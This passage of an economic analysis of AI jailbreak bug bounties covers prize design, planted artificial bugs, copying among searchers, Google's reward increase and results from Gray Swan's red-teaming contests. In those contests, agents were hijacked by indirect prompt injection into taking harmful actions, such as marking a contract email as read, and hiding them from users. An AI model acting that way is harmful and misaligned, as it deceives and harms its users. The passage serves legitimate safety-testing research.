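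Gated programmes also choose people by skill. In an extension of the model, people differ in their chance of finding the fault, and the better searchers are willing to bear higher costs. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that selecting for skill can raise or lower success, because it also changes the size of the crowd.

### How large should the prize be?

A higher prize always makes success more likely in this model, but at some point it costs more than it is worth. If finding the fault is worth W to the company, the best prize maximises (W − V) multiplied by the chance of success. With an unlimited crowd, this prize is:

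V = W × c₀ × ln(Wq ÷ c₀) ÷ (Wq − c₀)

The company should attract searchers until one more would add no more value than the $250 that person costs. At that point the chance of missing the fault is c₀ ÷ (Wq). With q = 1/2 and a lowest cost (c₀) of $250, a company that values the find (W) at $10,000 should offer about $1,580 and accept a 5% chance of missing the fault. If the find is worth $100,000, the best prize is about $2,660 and the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.5%. The best prize rises by only about 70% when the value of the find rises tenfold, because a few extra searchers remove most of the remaining risk.

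W is what the find is worth to the company, which may be much less than what it is worth to everyone. Suppose a jailbreak would do $10,000 of harm, but only $1,000 of it to the company. The company's best prize would be about $690, and it would miss the fault half the time instead of 5% of the time. If a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people unconnected to the company. A prize that makes commercial sense could therefore be much too small for the public.

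With a smaller crowd, there is no general rule for whether the company should raise or lower the prize when it invites more people. Fewer people find the search worthwhile as the crowd grows, which is a reason to raise the prize, but the company also needs a smaller share of the crowd to take part, which is a reason to lower it.

### One prize or several?

Most bounty programmes pay only the first person to report a fault. In the model, this attracts the most searchers for a fixed sum of money. Money set aside for a second prize goes unused if only one person finds the fault. Splitting the money equally into as many prizes as there are people attracts the fewest searchers.

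The prize arrangement that leads to the most faults being found isn't necessarily the best one for the company. In one example, two people each have a search cost that is equally likely to be any amount up to $1,000, anyone who searches is certain to find the fault, and finding it is worth $2,000 to the company. With a single $1,000 prize, the chance that the fault is found is 89%, and the company gains $889 on average. If the company instead offers $750 for first place and $250 for second, the chance falls to 84%, but the average gain rises to $960 because the average payout drops from $889 to $720.

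A smaller single prize of about $857 would attract the same number of searchers and cost the same on average. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a company free to choose the amount never needs more than one prize.

The result depends on searchers caring only about their average winnings. Akgul and colleagues found that uncertain income keeps some software bug hunters from hunting full-time. These hunters might accept a lower average in return for steadier pay. A small payment for duplicates might attract them, even though it would waste money in the model.

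### Many faults and one crowd

A real AI model has many possible faults, and a searcher doesn't know in advance which ones exist. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) extends the theoretical model to cover this. Each fault has its own prize, probability of existing and value of q. A single cost covers searching for all the faults, so people add up the expected rewards before deciding whether to take part.

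In a large public programme, a fault that exists is found with probability 1 − exp(−qκ), where κ is again the average number of searchers. With the 3.19 searchers from the earlier example, the differences between faults are large:

| Chance that one searcher finds the fault (q) | Chance that the crowd finds it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% |

The programme would need about 32 searchers for an 80% chance of finding the fault with q = 5%, and about 161 if q = 1%. A programme can therefore receive many reports and still miss most of the difficult faults, even when every participant is looking for them.

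Doubts about whether a fault exists also discourage people from searching. In the earlier example, the prize is $1,000, q = 1/2 and the lowest cost is $250. If there is only a 50% chance that the fault exists, a searcher without rivals would expect to win $250, which is no more than the lowest cost, so nobody searches. If the company makes its model safer but keeps the prize the same, it may lose its searchers before it has fixed every fault.

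### Planting an artificial bug

Gersbach and colleagues propose that companies plant a bug of their own and offer a prize for finding it. The planted bug is worthless to the company, but it gives people a reason to search because they know it exists and the company can make it easy to find. They may also find real bugs while looking for it. One planted bug is enough, because money offered for a harder one would attract more people if the company added it to the prize for the easiest one.

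In their numerical example, again taking one unit as $1,000, a company invites two people whose search costs are spread evenly up to $1,000. There is a 50% chance that a real fault exists. If it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it, and the find is worth $2,000 to the company. The company can promise at most $500 in prizes. If it offers the full amount for the real fault, its average gain is $88. It can raise that gain to $111 by adding a planted bug that every searcher will find, for example by offering about $340 for the real fault and $160 for the planted one. The chance of finding the real fault, if it exists, then rises from 12% to 21%.

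Planting a bug helps only if offering the whole budget for real faults would attract fewer searchers than the company wants. In this example, that happens when the budget is below about $941. Planting is therefore most useful when finding real faults is very valuable or the budget is small.

The budget in the model limits what the company promises, which can be much more than it expects to pay. Suppose a fault certainly exists but q is only 5%, and the lowest cost in a large public programme is $250. A $1,000 prize for the fault attracts nobody. If the company instead splits that into $200 for the real fault and $800 for an easy planted bug, about 3.2 people search and the chance of finding the real fault is about 15%. Without the planted bug, the company would have to promise about $5,400 to attract the same number of people. The average payout would be about $800 either way, because the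 company would rarely have to pay the larger prize.

The proposal is therefore more useful to a small organisation that can't risk a large payout than to a developer that already offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. It would also suit searchers who dislike risk, because a planted bug gives them a much better chance of earning something.

One objection is that people may stop searching once they find the planted bug. The model assumes that participants search equally hard for every bug, but real searchers would notice that an easy bug pays $800 and a difficult one only $200. The company could partly solve this by making the planted bug hard enough that people have to explore the system properly before they find it, although a harder bug attracts fewer people.

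Searchers also need to trust the company, which could claim that a real find was the planted bug and pay the smaller prize, or promise a planted bug that didn't exist. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the company publish a cryptographic commitment before the search begins. This works like a sealed envelope whose contents the company can reveal later but can't change. A zero-knowledge proof could show at the outset that the bug exists without revealing where it is, though the tools for this are still difficult to use. A notary could also confirm that the company had planted the bug.

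Planting a bug in ordinary software is easier than giving a language model one particular weakness without affecting the rest of its behaviour. The company also may not know how difficult the model's weakness is to find. It could instead plant the weakness in a filter around the model. For example, the cookery company from earlier could set its filter to let through meringue recipes whenever the user mentions a birthday. The weakness would be harmless if the wrong person found it, but it would mostly attract people who are good at testing filters.

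Planted bugs have other uses, such as estimating how thoroughly people have searched. A company could also triage reports by giving priority to those from people who had found the planted bug. Gersbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found fewer than a quarter of the reports on major bounty platforms were valid. A new planted bug might also revive an old programme. Gersbach and colleagues cite another study in which the probability of finding bugs fell in proportion to 1 ÷ t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, the probability after ten weeks is about 40% of what it was after one.

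### Do people search all or nothing?

Neither of these papers tests its assumptions on AI models, so one can only judge how well they fit from how people attack models and how the programmes work. The assumption that people either search fully or stay out suits gated programmes fairly well, because an applicant has to do a lot before sending the first prompt. It suits public programmes less well, because someone can try a chatbot for 20 minutes and give up with very little lost.

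In Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's model (*Merchants of vulnerabilities*, 2024), people choose how hard to search. Experts who report bugs compete with attackers who exploit them, and whoever finds a bug first wins. Each person's effort is inversely proportional to the total number of experts and attackers. With 10 attackers, increasing the number of experts from 10 to 30 doubles the total from 20 to 40, so each expert works half as hard. Tripling the number of experts therefore raises their combined effort by only 50%.

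So each extra person still adds less than the one before when effort can vary. But the attackers also work half as hard, a benefit the crowdsearch papers leave out. Gal-Or and colleagues find that the best number of experts to invite to a gated programme is smaller than the expected number of attackers.

Many jailbreaks don't fit this race. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that an attack usually alerts the company, which then fixes the flaw. Someone using a jailbreak may not alert anyone, and several attackers can use the same one for months. Inviting more honest searchers might still get it fixed sooner, but it would do less to discourage attackers, because they don't have to find it first.

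In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) model experts who choose how hard to work but also face a cost of taking part, such as the work required by a platform's anti-spam rules. In their main example, raising this cost by 36% reduces the number of experts from about 26 to nine. Those who remain work about 17% harder, but total effort still falls by 60%. These numbers are illustrative rather than drawn from data, and Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that software hunters respond only weakly to larger rewards. Still, the result suggests that the cost of taking part matters even when people can choose how hard to work.

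### Are searchers competing for the same prize?

Adding participants lowers each person's expected reward only if they are competing for the same money. In jailbreak bounties, whether they are depends on what the company counts as one failure.

At one extreme, the company counts every working jailbreak as a separate find and pays for each one. Rivals then don't affect anyone's expected payout, so everyone whose cost is below qV searches. In the first example, with ten people invited and a $1,000 prize, this would raise the chance of finding at least one jailbreak from 48% to 74%, and the average total payout from $484 to $1,250. With 100 people, the company would almost certainly get at least one jailbreak, but it would pay out $12,500 on average.

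At the other extreme, the company treats all jailbreaks of the same filter as one failure and pays once, as in the original model. Most companies are probably somewhere in between, and searchers often can't tell where. A searcher who expects a strict decision will act as if there were more rivals, so vague rules about duplicates can discourage people from searching even if the company is generous in practice.

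### How copying shrinks the crowd

The models also assume that each searcher's success is independent of everyone else's. This is doubtful for language models, because people can reuse a jailbreak they saw on social media without understanding how it works. If ten people try the same method, it will work for all of them or none, apart from some luck in the model's answers, so together they are not much more likely to find a new failure than one person would be.

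Suppose 20 people search, and each distinct method has a 10% chance of finding the fault:

| Distinct methods among the 20 people | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |

If participants copy each other, the company might believe that 20 people have tested its model when it has received only five independent attempts. Copying also makes searching less rewarding, because people who use the same successful method compete for the same prize.

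Both effects appear in the earlier example, with an unlimited crowd, a $1,000 prize and a lowest cost of $250. Suppose there are only two methods, each with a 50% chance of working, and every searcher picks one at random. The average number of searchers falls from 3.19 to about 2.24, and the chance of success falls from 80% to 56%. A larger prize would raise the chance of success a little, but never above 75%, because there is a 25% chance that neither method works.

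Copying also has an advantage, because people who learn from each other become better searchers. If twenty people each have an independent 5% chance of finding the fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If sharing leaves only five distinct methods but raises each one's chance to 20%, the overall chance is 67%. So whether sharing helps depends on whether people build on what they read or just repeat it.

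Evidence from software is mixed. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of a bounty platform during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a surge of searchers led to a disproportionate rise in duplicates. They also cite data from RAND, a US research organisation, on how often different people discover the same vulnerability. The rate was below 1% over 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. Software searchers may therefore rarely find the same vulnerabilities during a short programme. Jailbreakers probably overlap more, because a successful prompt can spread quickly.

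A company that wants independent attempts could invite people from different fields or ask hunters not to share methods until the programme ends. The second option would make it harder for hunters to learn from one another's reports.

### People who come back

In the models, everyone makes one decision and then the search ends. Real searchers can return, and their second search is usually cheaper because they already know the rules and the system. If experience cut the lowest cost in the first example from $250 to $100, an unlimited crowd would find the fault about 99% of the time instead of 80%. This is a good reason to keep a programme open, or at least to invite the same people again.

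But people who have found nothing also have reason to think there is less to find. Suppose a searcher believes there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search is worth 25% of the prize. If it fails, the probability that the jailbreak exists falls to one third, and a second, equally good search is worth about 17% of the prize. The searcher's costs would have to fall by a third for the second search to be as attractive as the first.

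Returning searchers may also run out of ideas, which would make their second attempt worth even less. A new version of the model can bring them back, because it may have new weaknesses and they already know the rules.

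## Do larger rewards bring better searchers and more serious finds?

The theory of bounty search predicts that people will search more when the reward rises, but it can't predict how much more, or who will take part. The best evidence is from Google, which raised the rewards in its main bug bounty programme in July 2024 after leaving them almost unchanged since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares what outsiders found before and after the increase. All six authors had positions at Google Research, which gave them access to records that other researchers can't see.

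### What Google changed

Google's reward table sets a maximum for each type of flaw, depending on how important the affected product is. Staff decide the actual payment and can add bonuses or make deductions. Wang and colleagues describe the change as an increase of up to 200% at the top of the table, though some other rewards rose by more:

| Flaw | Maximum before | Maximum after |
|---|---|---|
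| Running code on Google's servers, most sensitive products | $31,337 | $101,010 |
| Unrestricted access to files or databases, most sensitive products | $13,337 | $75,000 |
| Running code on a user's device, most sensitive products | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Running code on Google's servers, least important products | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The data cover the 18 months before the reward increase and the six months from July 2024. In that time, 487 people found 957 separate vulnerabilities in the programme. Wang and colleagues compared it with two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. In those two programmes, 199 people found 367 vulnerabilities. The researchers merged duplicates and left out bugs from special events and from grants to selected hunters.

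### Did the total rise because of the money?

The average number of bugs rose about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), but something other than the reward may have caused it.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden jump in July 2024. They estimated a jump of about 13 bugs a month, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. They also looked for faster growth from July onwards, and again could not rule out that there was none. In a further test, the trends before and after July did differ (p = 0.004), but the test can't show what caused the change. Hunters can take months to find a bug, so six months of data may be too little to show a clear effect.

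The comparison programmes also grew, by about 11%. If the main programme would have grown at the same rate anyway, the higher rewards brought in about nine extra bugs a month instead of 13.

It is unclear whether the higher rewards increased the total at all, because the result also depends on Google's Cloud products, which had accounted for roughly 40% of the programme's bugs. In October 2024 Google gave them a separate programme with similarly high rewards, and the announcement itself may have attracted people. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs from the data, the total no longer rose, but that might be because a large grant in December drew top hunters away from the remaining products.

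The average payment per bug rose from $1,507 to $4,175, and monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Even if the larger rewards caused the whole increase in the number of bugs found, each extra bug cost about $11,500, which is poor value unless the new bugs were more serious than the old ones.

### More serious bugs

Wang and colleagues measured seriousness in three ways. A bug's tier reflects the importance of the affected product, and Tier 0 is the highest. Its severity describes the attack itself. Staff could also mark an exceptionally good report as having high merit.

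For each group, the researchers calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. For all bugs, this is 37% ÷ 177%, or about 0.21. At that elasticity, a company that receives 100 bugs a month would receive about 121 if it doubled its average reward, compared with 300 at an elasticity of 2.

| Kind of bug | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
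|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | About 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The monthly averages imply that hunters found six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. There was a clear jump in July, and the increase remained when the researchers excluded Cloud bugs. However, the old and new reward tables group Google's products differently, so some of the increase may come from how staff labelled the bugs.

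Relabelling products would not explain why high-merit reports rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. The evidence on severity is weaker. The number of severe bugs rose after the change, but without a clear jump, and their share of all bugs rose by an amount that could easily be chance. Google probably got more bugs in its most important products and more excellent reports, but it is less clear that the typical attack became more dangerous.

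The exact elasticities are less reliable than the counts. Google sets the maximum rewards, but the average payment also rises when people find more serious bugs. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards stayed about the same.

### Veterans and a few productive newcomers

To see who found the extra bugs, Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted a report before the increase, from people who first submitted one after it. The veterans found fewer bugs in total than before, which was normal because some hunters leave or run out of ideas in any six months. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. The share of bugs in ordinary Google products fell by about half, which fits with hunters moving to the products where rewards had risen most.

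The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most people who submitted a first report still never found a real bug. But a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, and newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023. Very few of them came from the comparison programmes. A manager who counted only new participants would probably have concluded that the increase in rewards had failed.

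The gains may not last. The total kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs became less frequent later that year, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and more hunters were using AI tools, so it is hard to tell how much effect the 2024 increase still had.

### A weak response on HackerOne

An earlier study of many companies, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), found that a programme's average bounty made little difference to the number of valid reports it received each month. The study used records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020, supplied by HackerOne, where Ng worked. It allowed for the programme's age and the company's industry, revenue, fame and speed in resolving reports.

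The median programme received four valid reports a month. In the main estimates, doubling the bounty added about half a report a month, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. Fame and revenue mattered even less. A company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more reports a month than one at the 25th. Sridhar and Ng conclude that small companies can benefit from bounties without paying much.

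Sridhar and Ng also think their elasticity estimate is probably too low, because they had no reliable measure of severity. Severe bugs are rarer and earn more, so a month with a few severe finds can look like a month when high rewards drew little interest. A company may also raise its bounty because few reports are coming in. Sridhar and Ng used statistical methods to deal with similar problems in other variables, but not in the bounty itself.

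In *Hacking for Good*, an earlier version of the work, Sridhar (2019) found the same elasticity. Sridhar also found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to existing ones, while the 2021 article found no significant effect. The estimate for bounties therefore stayed the same despite some changes to the analysis, but the effect of competition from new programmes is still uncertain.

### Can both studies be right?

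For all bugs combined, the studies' elasticity estimates are similar, at 0.21 for Google and 0.1 to 0.2 for HackerOne. Wang and colleagues find the large response only when they look at particular kinds of bug, and an average can easily hide it. Suppose a company that receives 100 ordinary bugs and five serious ones doubles all its rewards. If the elasticity is 0.1 for ordinary bugs and 2 for serious ones, the company then receives 110 ordinary bugs and 15 serious ones. The number of serious bugs has tripled, but the total has risen by only 19%.

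Larger rewards may increase finds of serious bugs more than finds of less serious ones, because more of the serious bugs remain to be found. If three people search for an easy bug that each has a 50% chance of finding, the formula for a large crowd gives a 78% chance that someone finds it. With six people, the chance rises to 95%, about a fifth higher. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding a bug, doubling the number of searchers almost doubles the chance that someone finds it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that hunters were already finding most of the easy bugs.

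A low elasticity of finds therefore doesn't prove that people ignore money. They may search much more and find only a little more.

The effect of raising rewards could also depend on what competing programmes pay. Wang and colleagues know of no major reward changes at Google's main competitors during their study, so Google became relatively more attractive. On HackerOne, several companies may have raised their bounties at about the same time, leaving hunters with little reason to switch. If every AI developer doubled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did when it raised its rewards alone.

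Motives other than money probably explain part of the difference. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that new hunters want exposure and care little about the size of the bounty, while the best hunters have other opportunities and respond more to it. Research cited by Sridhar and Ng found that the top 7% of hunters account for nearly 40% of valid reports. The sums also differed greatly. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, so doubling it would not change many people's plans, whereas Google raised its top reward by nearly $70,000.

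Oyama and colleagues interpret the low elasticity as a sign that hunters value reputation more than the bounty. They argue that higher rewards therefore can't easily compensate for rules that make taking part unpleasant. This seems right for ordinary reports, but Google's results suggest it may not hold for the people who find the most valuable bugs.

### Rewards for failures in AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards. Anthropic's maximum for a new universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 in July 2026.

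OpenAI announced the increase without saying how many people had applied, tried or succeeded at the old reward. Even if it later publishes a count of winners, the comparison will be difficult, because OpenAI also turned a time-limited campaign into a continuing programme and added a new model, GPT-5.6. The closest thing to a fair test is the older GPT-5.5, but it stayed in the programme for only 18 days after its reward doubled, which is very little time given how slowly the effects appeared at Google.

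Google's experience probably applies in part to bug bounties for AI models. Large rewards may persuade a few excellent searchers to spend months on a difficult model, but some of Google's gains came from newcomers who could start right away. In OpenAI's biology programme, they would first have to apply and be admitted. If OpenAI selects participants mainly for their record, it may turn away some of the people the higher reward attracts.

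Sridhar and Ng report that hunters become much more active when a company starts to publish the bugs they find. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement gets less public credit, so a confidential programme may have to offer larger rewards to compensate.

Differences between rewards also matter, since Google's veterans moved towards the products that paid more. OpenAI's public safety programme pays at most $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible failures, according to SecurityWeek. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the maximum for ordinary security flaws rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A hunter who can do both now has more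 reason to look for ordinary security flaws than for ways to hijack an agent.

### What has OpenAI's safety programme paid?

A high maximum reward is a poor guide to what most people earn. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, gives Bugcrowd figures from a few days after the safety programme's public launch in March 2026. OpenAI had rewarded two reports under that programme, for an average of $500. Its security programme had rewarded 417, with an average of $591 over the previous three months, less than 1% of the $100,000 maximum.

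These figures are consistent with, but don't confirm, the six rewards and $250 average in the June 2026 forum critique of AI bounties. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI paid the $250 minimum for each of four more reports between the end of March and June. All six rewards would then total about $2,000, less than a third of the maximum for a single report.

The critique also dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public version on 25 March 2026. The July date may come from the private bounty for biology jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI opened for applications on 17 July 2025, although the critique discusses OpenAI's biology programme separately.

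Alternatively, OpenAI may already have been running the safety programme privately. The two early rewards averaged $500, so at least one was above the minimum and must have fallen outside the critique's three-month window. If the author looked up the figures in early June, OpenAI paid that reward before the public launch. This is only a hint, because the window depends on the exact day the author looked.

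The correct date makes the record look better, because most of the six rewards came in about three months of public operation rather than over 11 months. The rate is still slow compared with the security programme, which rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in its first three years, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The low maximum reward might be part of the reason.

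### First finder, every find or partial success

Two programmes can offer the same average pay and still feel very different to a searcher. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a further 40% chance of getting only part of the way. If they find one, there is a 50% chance that somebody else has already reported a different one. These three offers are then worth the same on average:

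| What the company pays for | Reward | Expected pay | Chance of earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first universal jailbreak | $50,000 | $2,500 | 95% |
| Every distinct universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $2,500 | 90% |
| The first universal jailbreak, plus any partial success | $40,000, or $1,250 for partial success | $2,500 | 55% |

A searcher with a good salary might not mind which offer they get. Someone who depends on bounties would probably prefer the last one.

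Paying only the first finder gives people a reason to hurry, but little reason to continue once somebody has won. In the GPT-5 programme, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that passed the test with several prompts. Once those prizes were won, a searcher with a different method could get only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. People who don't know that somebody has won may also keep working for a prize they can no longer get.

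In software, slow repairs make this risk worse, because other hunters can find the same bug until the company fixes it. Sridhar and Ng found a median resolution time of 52 days. If the chance that another hunter finds the bug is 1% each day, there is a 41% chance that someone will find it within 52 days and earn nothing. Jailbreaks can take longer to fix properly, so more people may waste time on ones that have already been reported.

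If the company pays for each distinct find, as Anthropic offered to do in August 2024, searchers can keep earning after the first success and lose less when a rival succeeds. But they may then produce variations on what already works. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, a variation takes five, and each earns $1,000. The searcher makes $10 an hour from the original and $200 an hour from the variation. A sensible searcher would keep making variations until the company stopped accepting them, so the company needs a clear test of what is new.

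Paying for partial success gives people some return on a long search and shows them that they are making progress. For example, the first $50 rewards probably kept the security engineer at DEF CON in the contest. But searchers need to know in advance what they will get, and OpenAI says only that it may pay smaller awards for partial wins. If the searcher in the table thought they had a one in four chance of receiving the $1,250, the offer's expected value would fall from $2,500 to $2,125.

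Partial payment can also give people a reason to keep quiet, because the company may block a half-finished method once they report it. Suppose a searcher could claim $1,250 now or continue with a 10% chance of winning $40,000. Continuing is worth $4,000 on average, so they might wait, and the company would learn about the weakness later or not at all. The company could avoid this by letting people claim the partial reward and still compete for the full one, with access to the version of the model on which their method worked.

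Companies can also pay people for more than individual finds. According to Sridhar and Ng, Google gave established hunters a retainer for taking part regularly and added bonuses for results. A retainer removes much of the risk for people whose time is in demand, but newcomers have to prove themselves before they get one. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's security programme now has five loyalty levels, with larger bonuses at the higher ones, and pays extra for high-quality reports. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it also topped up bounties from the previous 30 days that would have earned more under the new ranges. If hunters come to expect this, they will have less reason to delay reporting a bug until the next increase.

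## How many failures are found for a given amount of effort?

A good reward can attract participants, but what a company gets for its money also depends on how often their attempts succeed and whether successes become rarer as the search goes on. Software bounties have the longest record. For AI models, the most useful figures come from Gray Swan's competitions, because Gray Swan's platform records failed attempts as well as successful ones.

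### Software finds slow down after launch

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that the rate of new finds falls roughly as 1 ÷ t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. Gersbach and colleagues cite the same decline. At that rate, the running total grows as t^0.6, so a programme with 100 finds after ten weeks would have about 152 after 20 weeks and 230 after 40.

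The slowdown happens partly because hunters find the easy bugs first and partly because hunters leave. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes draw hunters away from older ones, though the two later HackerOne studies disagree about this. A company can't tell from the number of finds per week alone whether its product has become safer or hunters have lost interest.

Each hunter also tends to find only a few bugs in any one programme. The frequency of k finds falls roughly as k^−1.85, so finding ten bugs is about 1.4% as common as finding one. There also seems to be an upper limit, though the paper gives it as about 40 bounties in one place and about 400 in another. A programme's total finds grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.14 times as many finds.

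Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep bringing in new hunters. Their advice is sensible, but the 1.10 doesn't prove that doubling a programme's crowd would more than double the number of bugs found. Large, complicated products probably attract more hunters and also contain more bugs. In the crowdsearch models, where the product stays the same, each extra searcher usually adds less than the one before.

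### A contest in hijacking agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest that Gray Swan held with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or health care. In 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen.

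An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and concealed the action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

Participants had advantages over real attackers. They could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and Gray Swan asked developers to turn off any extra filters around their models. But participants got only one turn with the agent, so they could not adapt to its response within the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

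After the organisers removed identical texts, 271,588 attempts remained. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634, and 8,648 of those succeeded.

### The yield depends on the unit

These totals give four different yields:

- Per attempt: 8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2%
- Per submission: 8,648 ÷ 67,634 = 12.8%
- Per participant: 8,648 ÷ 464 = 18.6 successes
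- Per prize dollar: 8,648 ÷ 40,000 = 0.22 successes, or $4.63 for each one

The rate per submission is four times the rate per attempt because participants discarded most of their failed attempts before submitting. A participant who submitted only attempts they felt sure about would have a higher rate per submission without being any better at attacking.

The choice of unit also matters when comparing contests. Gray Swan held a larger one, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It included indirect prompt injections and direct attacks through the chat window. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the prize pool was $171,800.

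| Measure | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Successes per participant | About 31 | 18.6 |
| Successes per $1,000 of prizes | About 361 | 216 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 |

Participants in the two contests found almost the same number of failures per attempt. The 2025 contest produced about two thirds more failures per participant and for a given amount of prize money, mostly because each person made more attempts, even though the prize pool per person was the same. It lasted more than a week longer and had more models and scenarios, so there was more to try.

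Comparing the percentages directly would greatly exaggerate any improvement. Zou and colleagues give a success rate of 27.1% for indirect prompt injections in 2025, compared with 3.2% in the later contest. But they divided successes by user sessions, and a session apparently contained several attempts. Their overall rate is 12.7% by session and only 3.4% by attempt. The later contest also required most attacks to stay hidden from the user, which made success harder whatever the model.

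The $4.63 is not the price of finding one more failure either, because neither contest's prize pool depended on the number of successes. The average prize money per success therefore fell as people found more. The 2025 pool also grew during the contest, from more than $130,000 in an early advertisement (*Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*) to $170,000 by 2 April, four days before the end (Gray Swan, 2025). The figure also leaves out the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and checking the results.

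After Google raised its rewards, it paid an average of $4,175 per bug, about 900 times what the arena paid per success. Google was paying for separate faults in real products, while a success in the arena was one text that had worked once in a simulation.

Participants probably care most about yield per hour. Some of Anthropic's figures include hours, but neither contest's do. If each attempt in the later contest took two minutes, people spent about 9,000 hours on it, or roughly an hour per success, and earned an average of $4.42 an hour. If each attempt took ten minutes, a success took about five hours and the average pay was under $1 an hour. People who did this for the money must have expected to do much better than average.

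### A few people made most of the attempts

The top 50 participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged about 152 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged 2.5, so few people were close to the overall mean of 18.6. Software bounties seem less lopsided. In the research that Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of hunters account for nearly 40% of valid reports.

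Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, but persistence may have mattered more than skill. If the top 50 made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. They made an average of about 4,800 attempts each, or nearly 230 a day for three weeks. At two minutes an attempt, that would take about 7.6 hours a day.

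The percentages are too rough to rule out a difference in skill. If the top group had exactly 86% of the attempts and 90% of the successes, it succeeded 3.3% of the time and everyone else 2.3%. The 50 people with the most attempts may also not be the 50 with the most successes. The best attackers may have chosen harder targets, which would hide some of their skill.

An organiser has good reason to try to keep its regular participants. Ten typical members of the top 50 accounted for about 1,500 successes, compared with about 1,000 for all 414 participants outside the top 50. The occasional participants could still be valuable if they found kinds of failure that the regulars missed, but a count of successes isn't enough to tell whether they did.

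### Why didn't the successes slow down?

For each model, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts, and the lines were nearly straight. If 100 of the first 5,000 attempts on a model succeeded, roughly another 100 of the next 5,000 did too. In the software programmes, by contrast, finds became less frequent.

Part of the explanation is that Maillart and colleagues measured finds against time. If half the hunters leave a programme and the rest keep succeeding as often as before, finds per week fall by half, but finds per attempt don't change. Finds in a software programme could therefore slow down over time and still form a straight line when plotted against attempts.

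The organizers also added 37 scenarios to the original four during the contest, in two main waves. These would have given participants fresh targets even if they had begun to run out of ideas for the earlier ones.

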